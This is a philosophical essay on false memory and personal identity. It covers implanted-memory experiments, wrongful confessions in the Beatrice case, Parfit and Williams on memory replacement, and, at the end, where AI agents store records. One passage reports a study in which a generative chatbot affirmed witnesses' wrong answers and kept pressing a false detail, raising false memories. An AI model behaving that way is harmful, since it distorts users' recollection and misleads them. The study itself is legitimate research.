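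Confabulation usually follows brain damage that impairs memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the term to Korsakoff's work on patients with amnesia, and reports that Bonhoeffer distinguished two kinds in 1901. Some confabulations are spontaneous and dreamlike. Others fill an awkward gap, often in answer to a question, and tend to use real memories misplaced in time. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a man called Henry, with damage to the frontal part of his brain, who correctly says that he is married with four children but says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he has four children after four months, he answers that they are adopted, which is also false. He believes both answers, so he isn't lying.

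A delusional memory, by contrast, is part of a wider and unshakeable false belief, and it need not fill a gap left by amnesia. Sully's patient, who was convinced that the good luck foretold by a fortune-teller had already arrived, is a documented case, though a sketchy one. Delusions also tend to be more extraordinary than a trip to hospital with a friend. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* mentions people who believe that God has chosen them for an important mission, or that they alone understand a complex conspiracy. Sully's patient had an obvious reason to want the belief to be true, but people with delusions of guilt believe things nobody would want to be true.

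The boundary between delusion and confabulation is uncertain. Henry was sincere and defended his answer under questioning, so conviction at a single moment does not distinguish them. A doctor may need to see whether the patient tells the same story a week later. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* notes that some theorists treat certain delusions and confabulations as the same thing. In both, patients may reason normally about everything else. On Bernecker's causal definition, many delusional memories would count as confabulations.

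For the memory theory, the typical content of a patient's false memories matters more than the diagnosis. A patient who confabulates from his own habits and marriage is drawing on his own life, so an apparent-memory criterion would usually identify the right person but get the deed or the date wrong. Delusions can also involve other people's acts. A man with a delusion of grandeur may claim somebody else's victory, as George IV did with Salamanca. A man with a delusion of guilt may seem to remember a stranger's crime, and on Locke's Great Day he would agree with his sentence for it.

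### Believing and seeming to remember

*A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) separates two components of remembering: the belief that an event happened in one's own past, and recollection, the experience of mentally reliving it. It gives the example of being born, which everyone believes happened to them but nobody recollects. People can also vividly recollect events that they don't believe took place.

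Only recollection is of much use to a follower of Locke. If my mother tells me that I once got lost in a shop, and I accept it because she is usually right, I have learned a fact about someone who happens to be me, much as a student learns that Socrates drank hemlock. Persuading people in an experiment that they once got lost therefore does not by itself give them an apparent memory of it. Much of the disagreement about these experiments arises because it is hard to tell belief from recollection in a transcript.

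### Lost in the mall

The best-known experiment began with a fourteen-year-old boy called Chris. His older brother helped invent a story that Chris had got lost in a shopping mall when he was five and that an elderly man had rescued him. Chris wrote about the invented event and three real ones every day for five days. A few weeks later he could describe the man's blue flannel shirt, glasses and balding head. When the researchers told him that one of the four events was false, he guessed that it was one of the real ones.

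Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, then tried a similar procedure on 24 people aged 18 to 53, 21 of them women. For each participant, a relative supplied three true stories from between the ages of four and six, and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in a mall at about that age. The researchers added a fourth story, made from details of the family's usual shopping trips, in which the child got lost, cried, and was helped by an elderly woman. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each event, and an interviewer then questioned them about the events twice, one to two weeks apart.

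Seven of the 24 participants remembered the false event fully or partially when they first read about it. One later decided that she did not, leaving six (25 per cent) who remembered it at both interviews. "Partial" memories included speculation about how and when the event might have happened, so some of the six may have believed the story without remembering the event. By the second interview, five of the six rated the clarity of the false event at 3.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.3 for the true events. Still, one woman who had correctly identified the false story then said she "totally" remembered walking around the dressing rooms while her mother was not where she had said she would be.

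Loftus and Pickrell offered an "existence proof" that people can be misled in this way, and made no claim about how many can be. For the philosophical argument, one participant who really did seem to remember would be enough. Critics doubted that there was even one, pointing to the small sample and the vague categories.

*Lost in the Mall Again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 participants to meet these criticisms. The researchers published their plans in advance and excluded another 63 people whose relatives said they might once have been lost in a shopping centre. They also defined their categories more carefully. A full memory meant that the participant substantially remembered the event. A partial memory required some element of remembering, however small, and not just speculation.

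The proportion of participants coded as having a false memory rose from 15 per cent on first reading to 35 per cent at the second interview, with 10 full memories and 33 partial ones making up the later figure. One participant described running down stairs into a shop called Penney's and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. The participant found it strange to recall this after remembering nothing at the previous interview.

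Before revealing the deception, Murphy and colleagues also asked the participants whether they remembered the event. Only 14 per cent said yes, and a further 52 per cent said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. Of the 17 who said they remembered, eight had already reported a memory when they first read the story, before any interviewer had pressed them for details. The interviews affected the coders' judgements much more than they affected what the participants thought they remembered.

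### How to count a false memory

Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalysed the Irish transcripts and concluded that only five participants, or 4 per cent, could reasonably be said to have a false memory. They divided the story into six core details, such as crying, being lost for a long time and being found by an older woman. They report in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* that nobody remembered all six. Participants with "full" memories recalled fewer than three on average, and a fifth of them did not explicitly remember being lost. About half of the 43 had described a real experience of being lost, or something like it, and clearly distinguished it from the suggested one. One of them said that getting lost in the shop "was a regular occurrence".

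Kimberley Wade, Elizabeth Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that memory is reconstructive, so we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real ones. Murphy and her colleague Ciara Greene objected to the list of details. They pointed out, according to Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025) in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, that none of the participants with full memories mentioned having been five years old, which few people would think to say in conversation. The count also gave the name of the shopping centre as much weight as the fact of being lost. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, criticise both teams because their coders often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was as low as 0.60 in the original coding and 0.49 in the reanalysis.

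Andrews and Brewin are right that a participant who says "that was a different time" does not have a false memory of the suggested event. But counting core details measures how much of the researchers' story someone has adopted, and a person could vividly seem to remember a woman in a navy skirt who never existed while ignoring the rest. The most relevant figure for the memory theory is the 14 per cent based on participants' own answers, because the theory concerns whether people seem to themselves to remember. It is not decisive, though, since Scoboria and colleagues warn that people may say "I remember" to please an interviewer.

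The dispute is also partly about Sully's distinction between inventing an event and distorting one. Suppose a man did get lost and panic as a child, but in a different shop, and now seems to remember that panic as part of the invented trip. On the causal condition, part of his recollection could still link him to the frightened child, although the event he describes did not occur. A defender of that condition can consider each part separately, so it does not matter to the defence whether a psychologist counts this as one false memory or none.

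### Inventing a crime

Locke's problem concerns deeds, especially those for which someone might be punished, whereas getting lost is something that happens to a child. In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) tried to persuade students at a Canadian university that, between the ages of eleven and fourteen, they had committed a crime that brought them into contact with the police.

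They sent questionnaires to the students' parents or other carers, and selected only students who, as far as the carers knew, had never had contact with the police. The interviewer told 30 of the 60 participants that they had committed theft, assault or assault with a weapon. She told the other 30 that they had experienced a frightening or upsetting event, such as a dog attack. Each student had three interviews of about forty minutes, roughly a week apart. The interviewer began with a true event to gain the student's trust, then described the false one, using the real name of a friend and the city where the student had lived.

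No student could recall the false event at first. The interviewer told the students that most people could recover such memories if they tried hard enough. She asked them to picture what the event would have been like and told them to practise this every night at home. She left long silences for them to fill and seemed disappointed when they remembered nothing. Shaw and Porter took several of these tactics from research on false confessions.

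Students counted as having a false memory only if they met six criteria, which included giving at least ten details, repeating the false location and the friend's name, and saying afterwards that they had believed the event was real but forgotten. In the crime group, 21 of 30 (70 per cent) met all six. Some described the police officers. On average, however, they rated their confidence in the false memory at 2.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for the true one.

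A student could meet these criteria, which look strict, by accepting the story and imagining how it might have gone. Shaw and Porter acknowledged that they had not separated false memories from false beliefs. Wade, Garry and Pezdek had two trained judges recode the transcripts for *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (2017). Using Shaw and Porter's criteria, the judges found the same 70 per cent. Using two schemes that did separate memory from belief, they found false memories in 30 and 26 per cent. Under both schemes, another 43 per cent had accepted that they committed the crime, or formed images of it, without appearing to remember it.

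Wade and colleagues then asked more than 300 members of the public to read some of the reports that Shaw and Porter had classed as false memories. In the first of two experiments, readers rated how confident they were that the student was remembering. Their average rating was 66 out of 100 for reports that the judges had also classed as memories, and 17 for those the judges had reclassed as beliefs. In *How Can Researchers Tell Whether Someone Has a False Memory?*, Shaw (2018) conceded that coding beliefs and memories separately would have been useful.

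The lower figure is more credible but still troubling. At that rate, eight or nine of the thirty students apparently came to remember stealing or attacking someone after about two hours of conversation. Shaw and Porter had made the crimes up, so there was no past thief or attacker with whom the apparent-memory criterion could identify these students. The criterion therefore does not imply that any of them is guilty, but it also cannot explain why they are innocent in a way that someone who forgot a real theft is not.

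The recoded rates are close to the average for experiments of this kind. Scoboria and colleagues applied the same coding scheme to 423 memory reports from eight studies, using criteria that included whether people accepted the suggestion, added to it, and described images and emotions. They classed 30.4 per cent as false memories and another 23 per cent as accepting the event to some degree. Earlier studies had reported rates from zero to 65 per cent. The pooled rate rose to 46.1 per cent when researchers included personal details and asked people to imagine the event, but did not show them a doctored photograph. No single rate therefore measures how suggestible people are, and these rates apply only to people who are being deliberately misled.

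### Chatbots and edited photographs

Questioning by a chatbot can also increase false memories. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) compared three ways of questioning people about a robbery they had witnessed as part of the experiment: a survey containing misleading questions, a chatbot with a fixed script, and a chatbot that used a large language model to compose its replies. The rate of false memories immediately afterwards was 21.6 per cent with the survey, 26.8 per cent with the scripted chatbot and 36.4 per cent with the generative one. The last rate was nearly three times that of a control group.

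The likely reason is that the generative chatbot responded to what people said. It told them their wrong answers were correct and kept pressing a false detail, such as a robber's tattoo, on people who had said they were unsure. Human interviewers who confirm wrong answers have a similar effect. A week later the generative chatbot's rate was 36.8 per cent, so the errors did not fade quickly, though the survey's rate had risen to 29.2 per cent by then.

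Edited photographs may mislead even people who have not been questioned. Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, describe how a phone might automatically remove bystanders from a picture and keep no copy of the original. If the place turned out to be a crime scene, the photographer might look at the picture again and honestly testify that nobody else was there.

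In both examples, a witness who wrongly remembers a tattoo or an empty street is still right about having been there, so even the apparent-memory criterion would identify the correct person. To produce George IV's problem, a chatbot would have to persuade people that they had committed the robbery themselves, much as Shaw and Porter's interviewer persuaded participants that they had committed crimes.

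### Memories made in mice

In all these experiments, researchers worked by talking to people or showing them things. In mice, they have acted directly on the cells that store a memory. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen brain cells produce a light-sensitive protein so that light can later switch those cells on. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) review their own work with this method in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (an engram is the physical trace of a memory).

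The work relies on the fact that a rodent shocked on the feet in an unfamiliar cage will freeze when it returns to that cage. *Revolutions in Neuroscience* explains that freezing is a rodent's characteristic response to fear. In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues had labelled cells that were active in part of a mouse's hippocampus while it learned to fear a cage. Switching on those cells with light was enough to make the mouse freeze again.

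Steve Ramirez and colleagues used the method in 2013 to produce a false memory. As *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* describes it:

1. They let a mouse explore cage A, where nothing bad happened, and labelled the cells that were active there.
2. They moved it to cage B and shocked it while using light to switch on the cells from cage A.
3. They returned it to cage A, and it froze, although it had never had a shock there.

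The mouse had been in cage A and had been shocked, and only the connection between the two was false. Sully's scarf-pin example is somewhat similar, because it joined a real loss to a theft that was only a guess.

In *Memory Formation in the Absence of Experience* (2019), Gisella Vetere and colleagues created memories in mice without using real events. They used light to stimulate the part of a mouse's smell system that responds to one odour, and at the same time stimulated pathways that signal reward or punishment. Afterwards the mice approached or avoided the real odour, depending on which pathway the researchers had stimulated, though they had never smelled it. This is the closest experiment yet to the case of the surgeon who builds a memory trace of Venice from nothing.

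But the mice only froze, or moved towards or away from a smell. Freezing in cage A is evidence that a mouse has linked the cage with danger, but not that it has the impression of having been shocked there on a particular occasion. Similarly, a woman who once got food poisoning from oysters may feel sick at the sight of them for years after she has forgotten the meal. Locke's theory requires a thinking being to represent a past action as its own. Freezing does not show that a mouse does this, and being shocked is not an action in any case. The experiments do support the causal analysis of memory, because they show that a physical trace can guide later behaviour and that researchers can tamper with it.

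### The Beatrice Six

In 1985 someone raped and murdered sixty-eight-year-old Helen Wilson in her apartment in Beatrice, Nebraska. Six innocent people were convicted. UC Irvine's *False memories led to guilt admissions in 1989 Nebraska murder* (2017) states that five took pleas and came to believe in their own guilt during suggestive interrogations. Newser's summary of a *New Yorker* article by Rachel Aviv reports that the blood and semen from the scene matched none of the six, and that in 2009 a judge found them innocent "beyond all doubt".

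JoAnn Taylor, one of the Beatrice Six, could still recall vivid details from the night of the murder, according to the interviewer in WVTF's *After DNA Exoneration, The Beatrice Six Share False Memories Of Murder* (2017). Newser mentions people who can still feel the pillow with which they believe they smothered Wilson. Another of the six, Debra Shelden, catches herself starting to describe the crime scene, and told Aviv that she doesn't remember what she did there "because I wasn't there, apparently". Accounts differ on how many of the six have such memories. UC Irvine counts two whose memories lasted for decades, while Newser writes of "many".

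Researchers call a confession like this internalised, to distinguish it from one that a suspect volunteers or makes only to end the pressure. Shaw and Porter describe the usual sequence, which Saul Kassin and others have reconstructed from wrongful convictions. Investigators present evidence that seems impossible to dispute. The suspect concludes that they must have committed the crime and forgotten it, and begins to describe what must have happened. When the investigators press for more, the suspect starts to supply details. Some suspects who come to believe they are guilty later seem to remember the crime. The *New Yorker* article examines the idea of repressed memory in the justice system. That idea could make it easier for a suspect to accept that they had forgotten a crime.

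The apparent-memory criterion implies that Taylor is the murderer, because it requires only that she seem to remember the murder. It implies the same of anyone else who seems to remember committing it. If two of the six seem to remember holding the pillow, each is the same person as the killer, and so they are the same person as each other. Edwards reached this result by imagining God creating a pair of replicas, but persistent questioning was enough to produce it in the Nebraska case.

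The DNA evidence shows that they were not the killer, but a determined Lockean might object that DNA identifies a living human body, and Locke distinguished the person from the human animal. If the prince had committed a murder before his soul entered the cobbler's body, a test on the cobbler's blood would wrongly clear him. So if we use the DNA evidence against Taylor's memory, we seem to be assuming already that persons stay with their bodies.

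The causal condition provides a better answer. Nobody suggests that any trace of the killer's experience reached Taylor's brain. Her apparent memories came from interrogations, which would be a reason to reject them even if we had no view about whether persons can change bodies. There may have been some causal route from the crime to what she now seems to remember, because detectives may let slip what they have learned from the evidence while questioning a suspect. But such a route carries information about the murder, not the murderer's experience of it, and it runs through other people's descriptions. Martin and Deutscher's limits on prompting would exclude it, as they exclude the story that Kent got back from Gray.

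Defenders of the apparent-memory criterion might add that people must also accept the remembered deed as theirs, which is close to what Winkler took Locke to mean by owning an action. Shelden's "apparently" suggests why this would not help. She has learned from outside evidence that she was not there, yet the description still comes to her. If seeming to remember is enough, a person like her remains the murderer even after she knows she is innocent. If she must also believe it, she was the murderer for some twenty years and stopped being one when she accepted a laboratory result. Both conclusions are absurd, because nothing she came to believe after 1985 could change who killed Helen Wilson.

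The human court that punishes Locke's drunkard can at least prove what he did, but the courts in the Beatrice case had people who seemed conscious of a deed that nobody could have proved against them without their help. Shaw and Porter cite the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, for the estimate that faulty confessions play a part in about a quarter of false convictions.

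The case also shows why apparent memory cannot determine who is to blame. Someone who seems to remember smothering an old woman may feel real remorse, and nobody should dismiss that suffering. But she feels remorse for something she did not do, and it gives no one else a reason to punish her. Locke trusted God to prevent such mistaken punishment. In this case, laboratory testing led to the mistake being corrected long after the convictions.

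### Which of the philosophers' cases are real

People sincerely seem to remember doing things they never did, including committing a murder, so philosophers don't need a thought experiment to establish this. Two people can seem to remember committing the same crime. An apparent memory can also survive the discovery that it is false, as Wiggins supposed when he imagined doubting that he had locked his door. George IV is a weak example of any of this. Those who cite him could cite Taylor instead, who is certainly innocent and whose apparent memory is supported by much better evidence than Thackeray's gossip about George.

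Other cases have only partial counterparts. The hypnotist who gives Kent a belief about his accident resembles Shaw and Porter's interviewer, except that the interviewer's story was false and took three meetings to implant. Work on mice is beginning to provide a counterpart to the surgeon who invents a scene of Venice, though a preference for a smell is much simpler than a memory of a church under a thundercloud. Locke feared that the consciousness of a crime might pass from the guilty to the innocent. In Beatrice, innocent people did acquire a consciousness of the crime, but it came from interrogators and their own imaginations rather than from the murderer.

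Jane's memory of Venice is still imaginary. Ramirez and Vetere altered memory traces within an animal's own brain and did not copy them from one animal to another. The prince who wakes in the cobbler's body and Charles, who seems to remember the whole life of Guy Fawkes, are also imaginary. The people in these studies acquired a false memory of a single episode, or at most of the events of one terrible night, and fitted it into a life they otherwise remembered normally.

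## How much false memory a continuing person can have

A student who left Shaw and Porter's laboratory seeming to remember a theft was still the same person who had entered it. One false memory among thousands of true ones makes little difference to who someone is, unless identity depends only on what a person seems to remember. It is harder to say whether someone with hundreds of false memories, or with only false ones, is still the same person.

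### What to do with a partly accurate memory

Most memories are partly right and partly wrong. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, point out that what we remember depends on our situation when we remember it, what has happened since, and how we now see ourselves, but they think we can still tell accurate memories from falsified ones. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2018), in *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, describe two common kinds of error. In misattribution, someone remembers an event but gets a key feature wrong, such as when it happened. In bias, someone's present beliefs and feelings change how they remember the past. One woman with amnesia, for instance, described her family's past as more loving and less quarrelsome than it had been.

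If only completely accurate memories counted towards identity, a man who remembered rain at his wedding, when the day was dry, would lose that link to the bridegroom. The same test would remove his links to much of the rest of his past. A more sensible rule would allow small errors, but it would need a limit on their size. It would also need the causal condition, since an accurate memory may come only from someone else's description, as Kent's came from Gray's.

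Another rule would count any memory that we can trace back to the person's experience of the event, however distorted it has become. The memory of the wedding would then count, even with the rain. A memory of a childhood party in which only one red balloon is right would also count, and it would count as much as a perfect memory.

We could instead weight each memory by how much of the experience it preserves. This seems the fairest rule, but nobody knows how to apply it. If someone remembers the right beach but the wrong decade, the memory might preserve nine-tenths of the experience or half of it, depending on what we want to know.

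For questions about identity, whose experience a memory comes from seems to matter more than how accurate it is. The bridegroom's memory comes from his own experience even if he is wrong about the rain. Accuracy matters more when we ask what he did, as a court would. The balloon case suggests that some of the original experience must survive in the memory, but not that most of it must.

### Parfit's threshold

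Parfit gives a rough answer to how many psychological connections a person needs. Someone today has a direct memory connection to someone in the past if the later person can remember having some of the earlier person's experiences. Carrying out an earlier intention is also a direct connection, as is keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. There might be several thousand such connections between today and yesterday, or only one, which Parfit thinks would be too few. He calls connectedness strong when someone has at least half as many direct connections from one day to the next as almost everybody normally has.

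Identity cannot consist in strong connectedness, because a person stays the same person even as strong connectedness fades. Parfit remarks that he cannot remember putting on his shirt that morning and has few memories of any particular day twenty years ago, yet he is the same person who lived through those days. His solution is that if each day in a chain is strongly connected to the day before, the first and last days are psychologically continuous, even if no memory reaches all the way back. So an old woman who has forgotten her schooldays can be continuous with the schoolgirl. Parfit adds that the continuity must have the right kind of cause and must not branch.

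This example uses invented figures and counts only memory links, although Parfit would also count other psychological connections. Suppose the normal number of memory links over a day is 1,000, so the threshold is 500. After an illness, a man called Tom has 620 apparent links, of which 120 are inventions, 60 are distorted memories of real events, and 440 are accurate.

| Rule | Links counted | Result |
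|---|---|---|
| Count every apparent memory | 620 | Passes |
| Count only accurate memories | 440 | Fails |
| Count every memory traceable to the event | 440 + 60 = 500 | Just passes |
| Weight distorted memories at one half | 440 + 30 = 470 | Fails |

Tom's memories are the same in every row, and only the rule changes. Under weighting, he would pass only if his distorted memories counted in full, which would mean not weighting them.

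However, the table applies a stricter standard to Tom than to other people, because the normal figure of 1,000 includes ordinary people's distorted memories. Suppose 200 of those 1,000 are distorted. If we count only accurate memories, the normal number falls to 800 and the threshold to 400, and Tom passes with 440. If we count each distorted memory as half, the normal number is 900 and the threshold 450, and he passes with 470. Parfit's test compares each person with nearly everyone else, so requiring accuracy threatens a person's continuity less than it first seems to, as long as we apply the requirement to everyone.

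The threshold is only a rough guide. If Tom forgot one more thing, his traceable links would drop to 499, and it would be absurd to conclude that he had died. Parfit admits that we cannot plausibly define exactly how many connections are enough. Tom might also survive with too few memory links, because he might keep his character, his plans and most of his beliefs. Parfit allows that these could be enough for someone to survive complete amnesia.

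Even Tom's 120 inventions may add to his psychological continuity, because Parfit counts a belief that lasts from one day to the next as a direct connection. If George IV sincerely believed he had charged at Waterloo, that belief linked him each morning to the King who had held it the night before, but not to anyone at the battle. Oddly, this means a settled delusion does more for a person's continuity than a confabulation that has changed by the next day.

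### Adding false memories and replacing true ones

Suppose a woman has 700 true memory links to her past. If an interviewer implants 300 false memories, she still has all 700 true links. If a surgeon instead replaces 300 of her true memories with false ones, she has only 400 true links left. Counting all her apparent memories, true or false, would mismeasure her connection to her past in both cases. The total would rise to 1,000 in the first, wrongly suggesting a stronger connection, and stay at 700 in the second, wrongly suggesting that nothing was lost.

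In the experiments on false memories of getting lost and committing crimes, the researchers added a memory and, as far as anyone knows, did not erase one. An added memory can confuse people about what they have done, but it leaves the links to their real past in place. Sometimes, though, a false memory displaces a true one. A suspect who comes to remember being at a murder may no longer recall the evening she actually spent at home.

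The speed of replacement also matters, perhaps more than it should. Suppose a surgeon replaces one in a hundred of a man's original memories every night for a hundred nights. Each morning the man has nearly all the memories he went to bed with, including the false ones from earlier nights, which now persist like any other belief. Since no single day breaks the chain of memory, he is continuous with the man who existed before the first operation, although he no longer remembers anything from that time. If the surgeon had replaced all the memories at once, the chain would have broken. A Lockean who dislikes this result could refuse to count implanted memories at all, even as lasting beliefs. The man would then fall below the threshold soon after the fiftieth night, unless his memories of the intervening days kept him above it.

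### Williams's prisoner

Williams considered complete replacement in "The Self and the Future", where he tells one story in two ways. In the first version, a machine gives A's body all of B's memories and character, and gives B's body all of A's. An experimenter will then give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. Before the exchange, A and B must each choose, on selfish grounds, which body gets the money and which is tortured. Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter tortures the person in that body instead. That person, who has A's memories, will protest that this is not what he chose, so it looks as if A and B have exchanged bodies.

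In the second version, a captor tells a prisoner that he will torture him tomorrow. Before the torture, he will make the prisoner forget this announcement, then everything else he can now remember, and will give him different impressions of his past. Williams thinks that none of this should comfort the prisoner. Williams can imagine going mad and "thinking perhaps that I am George IV or somebody", and the prospect of madness would only add to the horror. Learning that the new impressions fit another living man's past, or that the captor will copy them from that man's brain, would not help either. Yet this version describes the same events as the first, but from A's side and without saying what happens to B.

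Williams challenges anyone who thinks that A escapes the torture to say where in this series he does so:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. He loses them, and his character changes.
3. His character changes and he acquires invented memories that fit nobody's life.
4. His new character and memories fit the life of a real person, B.
5. They fit B because the machine has copied them from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
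6. The machine also gives B's brain A's memories and character.

For a memory theorist, the important step is from case 4 to case 5, where B's life first becomes a cause of the new memories in something like the way remembering requires. Williams doubts that this could matter to A. He says that if A can expect pain after acquiring false memories, it is hard to see why the source of those memories should change that.

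Harold Noonan defends the psychological account in *Personal Identity*, a 1989 book that shares its title with Hughes's article. He first argues that the protests in Williams's first version show which theory of identity people hold, but not whether it is true, because the machine copies their opinions about identity along with their memories. If A believed that people go where their bodies go, the person who woke in B's body would believe it too, and would dismiss his memories of A's life as illusions.

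Noonan then accepts Williams's challenge and draws the line between cases 4 and 5. People survive amnesia, changes of character and false memories. After ordinary amnesia, or even hypnosis and brainwashing, a person's mind still depends partly on his own past, and he may recover his memories after treatment or a knock on the head. In case 5, by contrast, the machine has to wipe A's brain clean (what the philosopher John Perry called a "brain zap") before it can make him psychologically identical with B. Nothing in the resulting mind depends on A's life, so A no longer exists, and B has in effect divided in two.

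On this view the prisoner is still right to be afraid, because the captor's announcement does not make clear which procedure he will use. Similarly, any of five prisoners would be afraid if they heard that one of them would be shot.

This reply fits the difference between adding memories and replacing them. The loss of every link to his own past threatens A, whether or not false memories fill the space. But the reply is awkward if the captor explains that he will wipe the prisoner's brain completely. Noonan's continuity theorist must then say that the prisoner will be dead before the torture begins and so has nothing to fear from it, which few prisoners would find convincing. Parfit makes the difficulty worse by having the surgeon operate while the victim is already in pain, so that the victim would have to cease to exist halfway through it. He also adds a moment of unconsciousness, so that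 memories of the last few seconds cannot link the victim to the person who wakes.

Parfit denies that there is always a fact about whether the victim survives. He imagines a surgeon with a row of switches, each of which replaces a few of the victim's memories with a few of Napoleon's. The victim clearly survives the first switch, but if the surgeon flips them all, the resulting man has nothing of the victim's mind. Somewhere in between, Parfit thinks, asking whether the victim is still there is like asking whether a shrinking pile of sand is still a heap. If we knew exactly how many memories he had kept, there would be nothing further to find out.

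Williams objects that the victim cannot use this information. He cannot half-expect the pain, since, as Richard Swinburne adds, "no half-tortures will be laid on". Noonan replies that we may not have a suitable emotion for every situation, particularly one nobody has faced before. That seems right, but Williams's principle still looks much simpler than its rivals. Williams holds that a person can reasonably fear future pain whatever happens to his mind first, short of unconsciousness.

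Williams chose pain because it depends so little on character or belief. Locke was more interested in deeds, and Williams and the continuity theorist disagree less about those. If the captor invents a murder and makes the prisoner remember it, as in case 3, both will say the prisoner is innocent. They disagree when the memories come from a real murderer's brain and nothing of the prisoner's own mind remains.

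### Life stories that have to fit the facts

In *The Constitution of Selves* (Schechtman 2018, first published in 1996), Marya Schechtman distinguishes two questions that people can mean by "Who am I?" An amnesiac is asking the reidentification question, because he wants to know which life has been his. A confused adolescent usually knows that already and is asking the characterisation question, which is about what sort of person she is. Schechtman complains that philosophers have concentrated on the first question and neglected the second. Her answer to the second is that people make themselves who they are by organising their experience as a continuing story, mostly without putting it into words. This fits her earlier objection that quasi-memory separates a memory from the life it belongs to.

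Since people can tell false stories about themselves, Schechtman sets two conditions on these stories, which Mackenzie and Poltera explain. The articulation constraint requires people to be able to explain, at least in part, why they act and feel as they do. The reality constraint requires the story to fit the facts. It excludes delusions, gross factual errors and beliefs that people refuse to revise despite contrary evidence. George IV's story could therefore include his dinner party but not his supposed charge at Waterloo.

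The legal scholar Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, is a harder case. One of her recurring delusions was that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. Mackenzie and Poltera agree with Schechtman that these killings are not part of who Saks is. But she did suffer from the delusion, and they argue that her life story would be inaccurate if it left this out. Saks came to understand herself only when she accepted that her illness was part of her. The same distinction applies to Debra Shelden, who was not at the murder in Beatrice but spent years believing she was. Mackenzie and Poltera also think that Schechtman asks for too much coherence, because a fragmentary story full of conflicts can still give someone a sense of who they are.

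The reality constraint raises a familiar difficulty. To reject George's claim that he led the charge, we have to know that he did not, and we cannot learn that from his own story. Bayne (2000), reviewing *The Constitution of Selves*, argues more generally that if a life story can be wrong, something other than the story must determine whose life it is about. He suggests that Lockean links of memory and intention might do this, and that the story might then determine which parts of that life are central.

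This objection is serious only if the story is supposed to answer the amnesiac's question. Someone who already knows which life is hers can check her story against it without circular reasoning. But Schechtman also claims that survival, moral responsibility, compensation and concern for one's own future all depend on characterisation. Bayne replies that a person should not usually be blamed for something she did not do. JoAnn Taylor's case shows why he is right, because she had not committed the murder even though it may have been central to her idea of herself for years.

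### Distorted memories in dementia

A rule that excludes all false memories can also be too harsh. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe a woman with dementia who vividly recalls a walk on the beach with her parents. She thinks it happened that morning, but it happened sixty years ago. Her memory comes with several false beliefs, including that she is young and that her parents are alive. But it also preserves the truth that she was once a girl who lived by the sea and loved those walks, which she now has few other ways of knowing.

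Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call a distorted memory "epistemically innocent" if it meets two conditions. It must significantly benefit the person's knowledge, and the person must have no access to a less distorted memory that would bring the same benefit. They have two benefits in mind. The memory gives people something to say about their past, so they can keep talking to others and learning from the replies, and it lets them hold on to some true beliefs about themselves. A man called RM, who had brain damage after a car accident, said that he had been his school's football player of the year four or five times running. He had won the award only once, but the exaggeration preserved his true belief that he had been good at football.

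Some evidence suggests that losing such memories does harm. In a study by Addis and Tippett, people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease who had lost more of their autobiographical memory gave fewer and vaguer answers to questions about who they were. But people with severe memory loss have reported greater well-being than people with mild loss. One hypothesis is that those with severe loss are freer to reconstruct their past in a flattering way. If so, feeling better about oneself doesn't show that one remembers one's past more accurately.

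Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett do not claim that distorted memories are good for people overall. Listeners who notice the errors may stop trusting the speaker, and the harms may outweigh the benefits. This matters in the dispute over SPECAL, a method of dementia care whose supporters advise against contradicting what patients say about the past. The Alzheimer's Society has criticised it as systematic deception. The argument for epistemic innocence does not settle that dispute. It also applies to memories with some truth in them, not to wholly invented or implanted ones.

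Schechtman's reality constraint should therefore apply to each part of a memory separately. The woman is wrong about the date and about her parents, but the walk belongs in her story. If the memory still derives from her experience of the walk, the tracing rule also counts it as a real link between her and the girl on the beach.

Its benefits do not depend on that link, however. By a sense of self, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett mean a set of beliefs about which person one is and what kind of person one is. Beliefs can comfort someone whether or not they are true. Suppose the woman's daughter, hoping to cheer her up, invents a walk on another beach, and her mother comes to remember it fondly. This false memory might steady her as well as her memory of the real walk, but it would not connect her to anything that happened. *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge* makes the related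 point that even if we cannot derive personal identity from memory, we learn nothing from this about how people should regard their own histories. If the woman later forgot both walks, she might have very little idea of who she was, but her daughter would still have good reason to think she was visiting her mother.

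## Edited, injected and misattributed records in AI systems

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools, such as email or a payment system, and carry out tasks in several steps. Much of what it keeps between sessions is ordinary text, which anyone with access to the right file can add to, rewrite, delete or copy. Such changes resemble copying Paul's memories into Jane's brain or giving a prisoner Napoleon's past, which no surgeon can yet do.

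### Where an agent keeps its past

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts a bare language model, which turns a prompt into a response and keeps no record of it, with an agent, which runs the model in a continuing loop and accumulates information as it goes. Information about an agent's past can be in four places:

- The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They mostly hold general knowledge and habits.
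- The context is the text the model processes when it produces a reply, including the conversation so far.
- The memory store is a set of files or a database outside the model, and it can hold what this particular agent has done and learned.
- The activity log lists messages and actions for engineers and auditors. The model may never read it.

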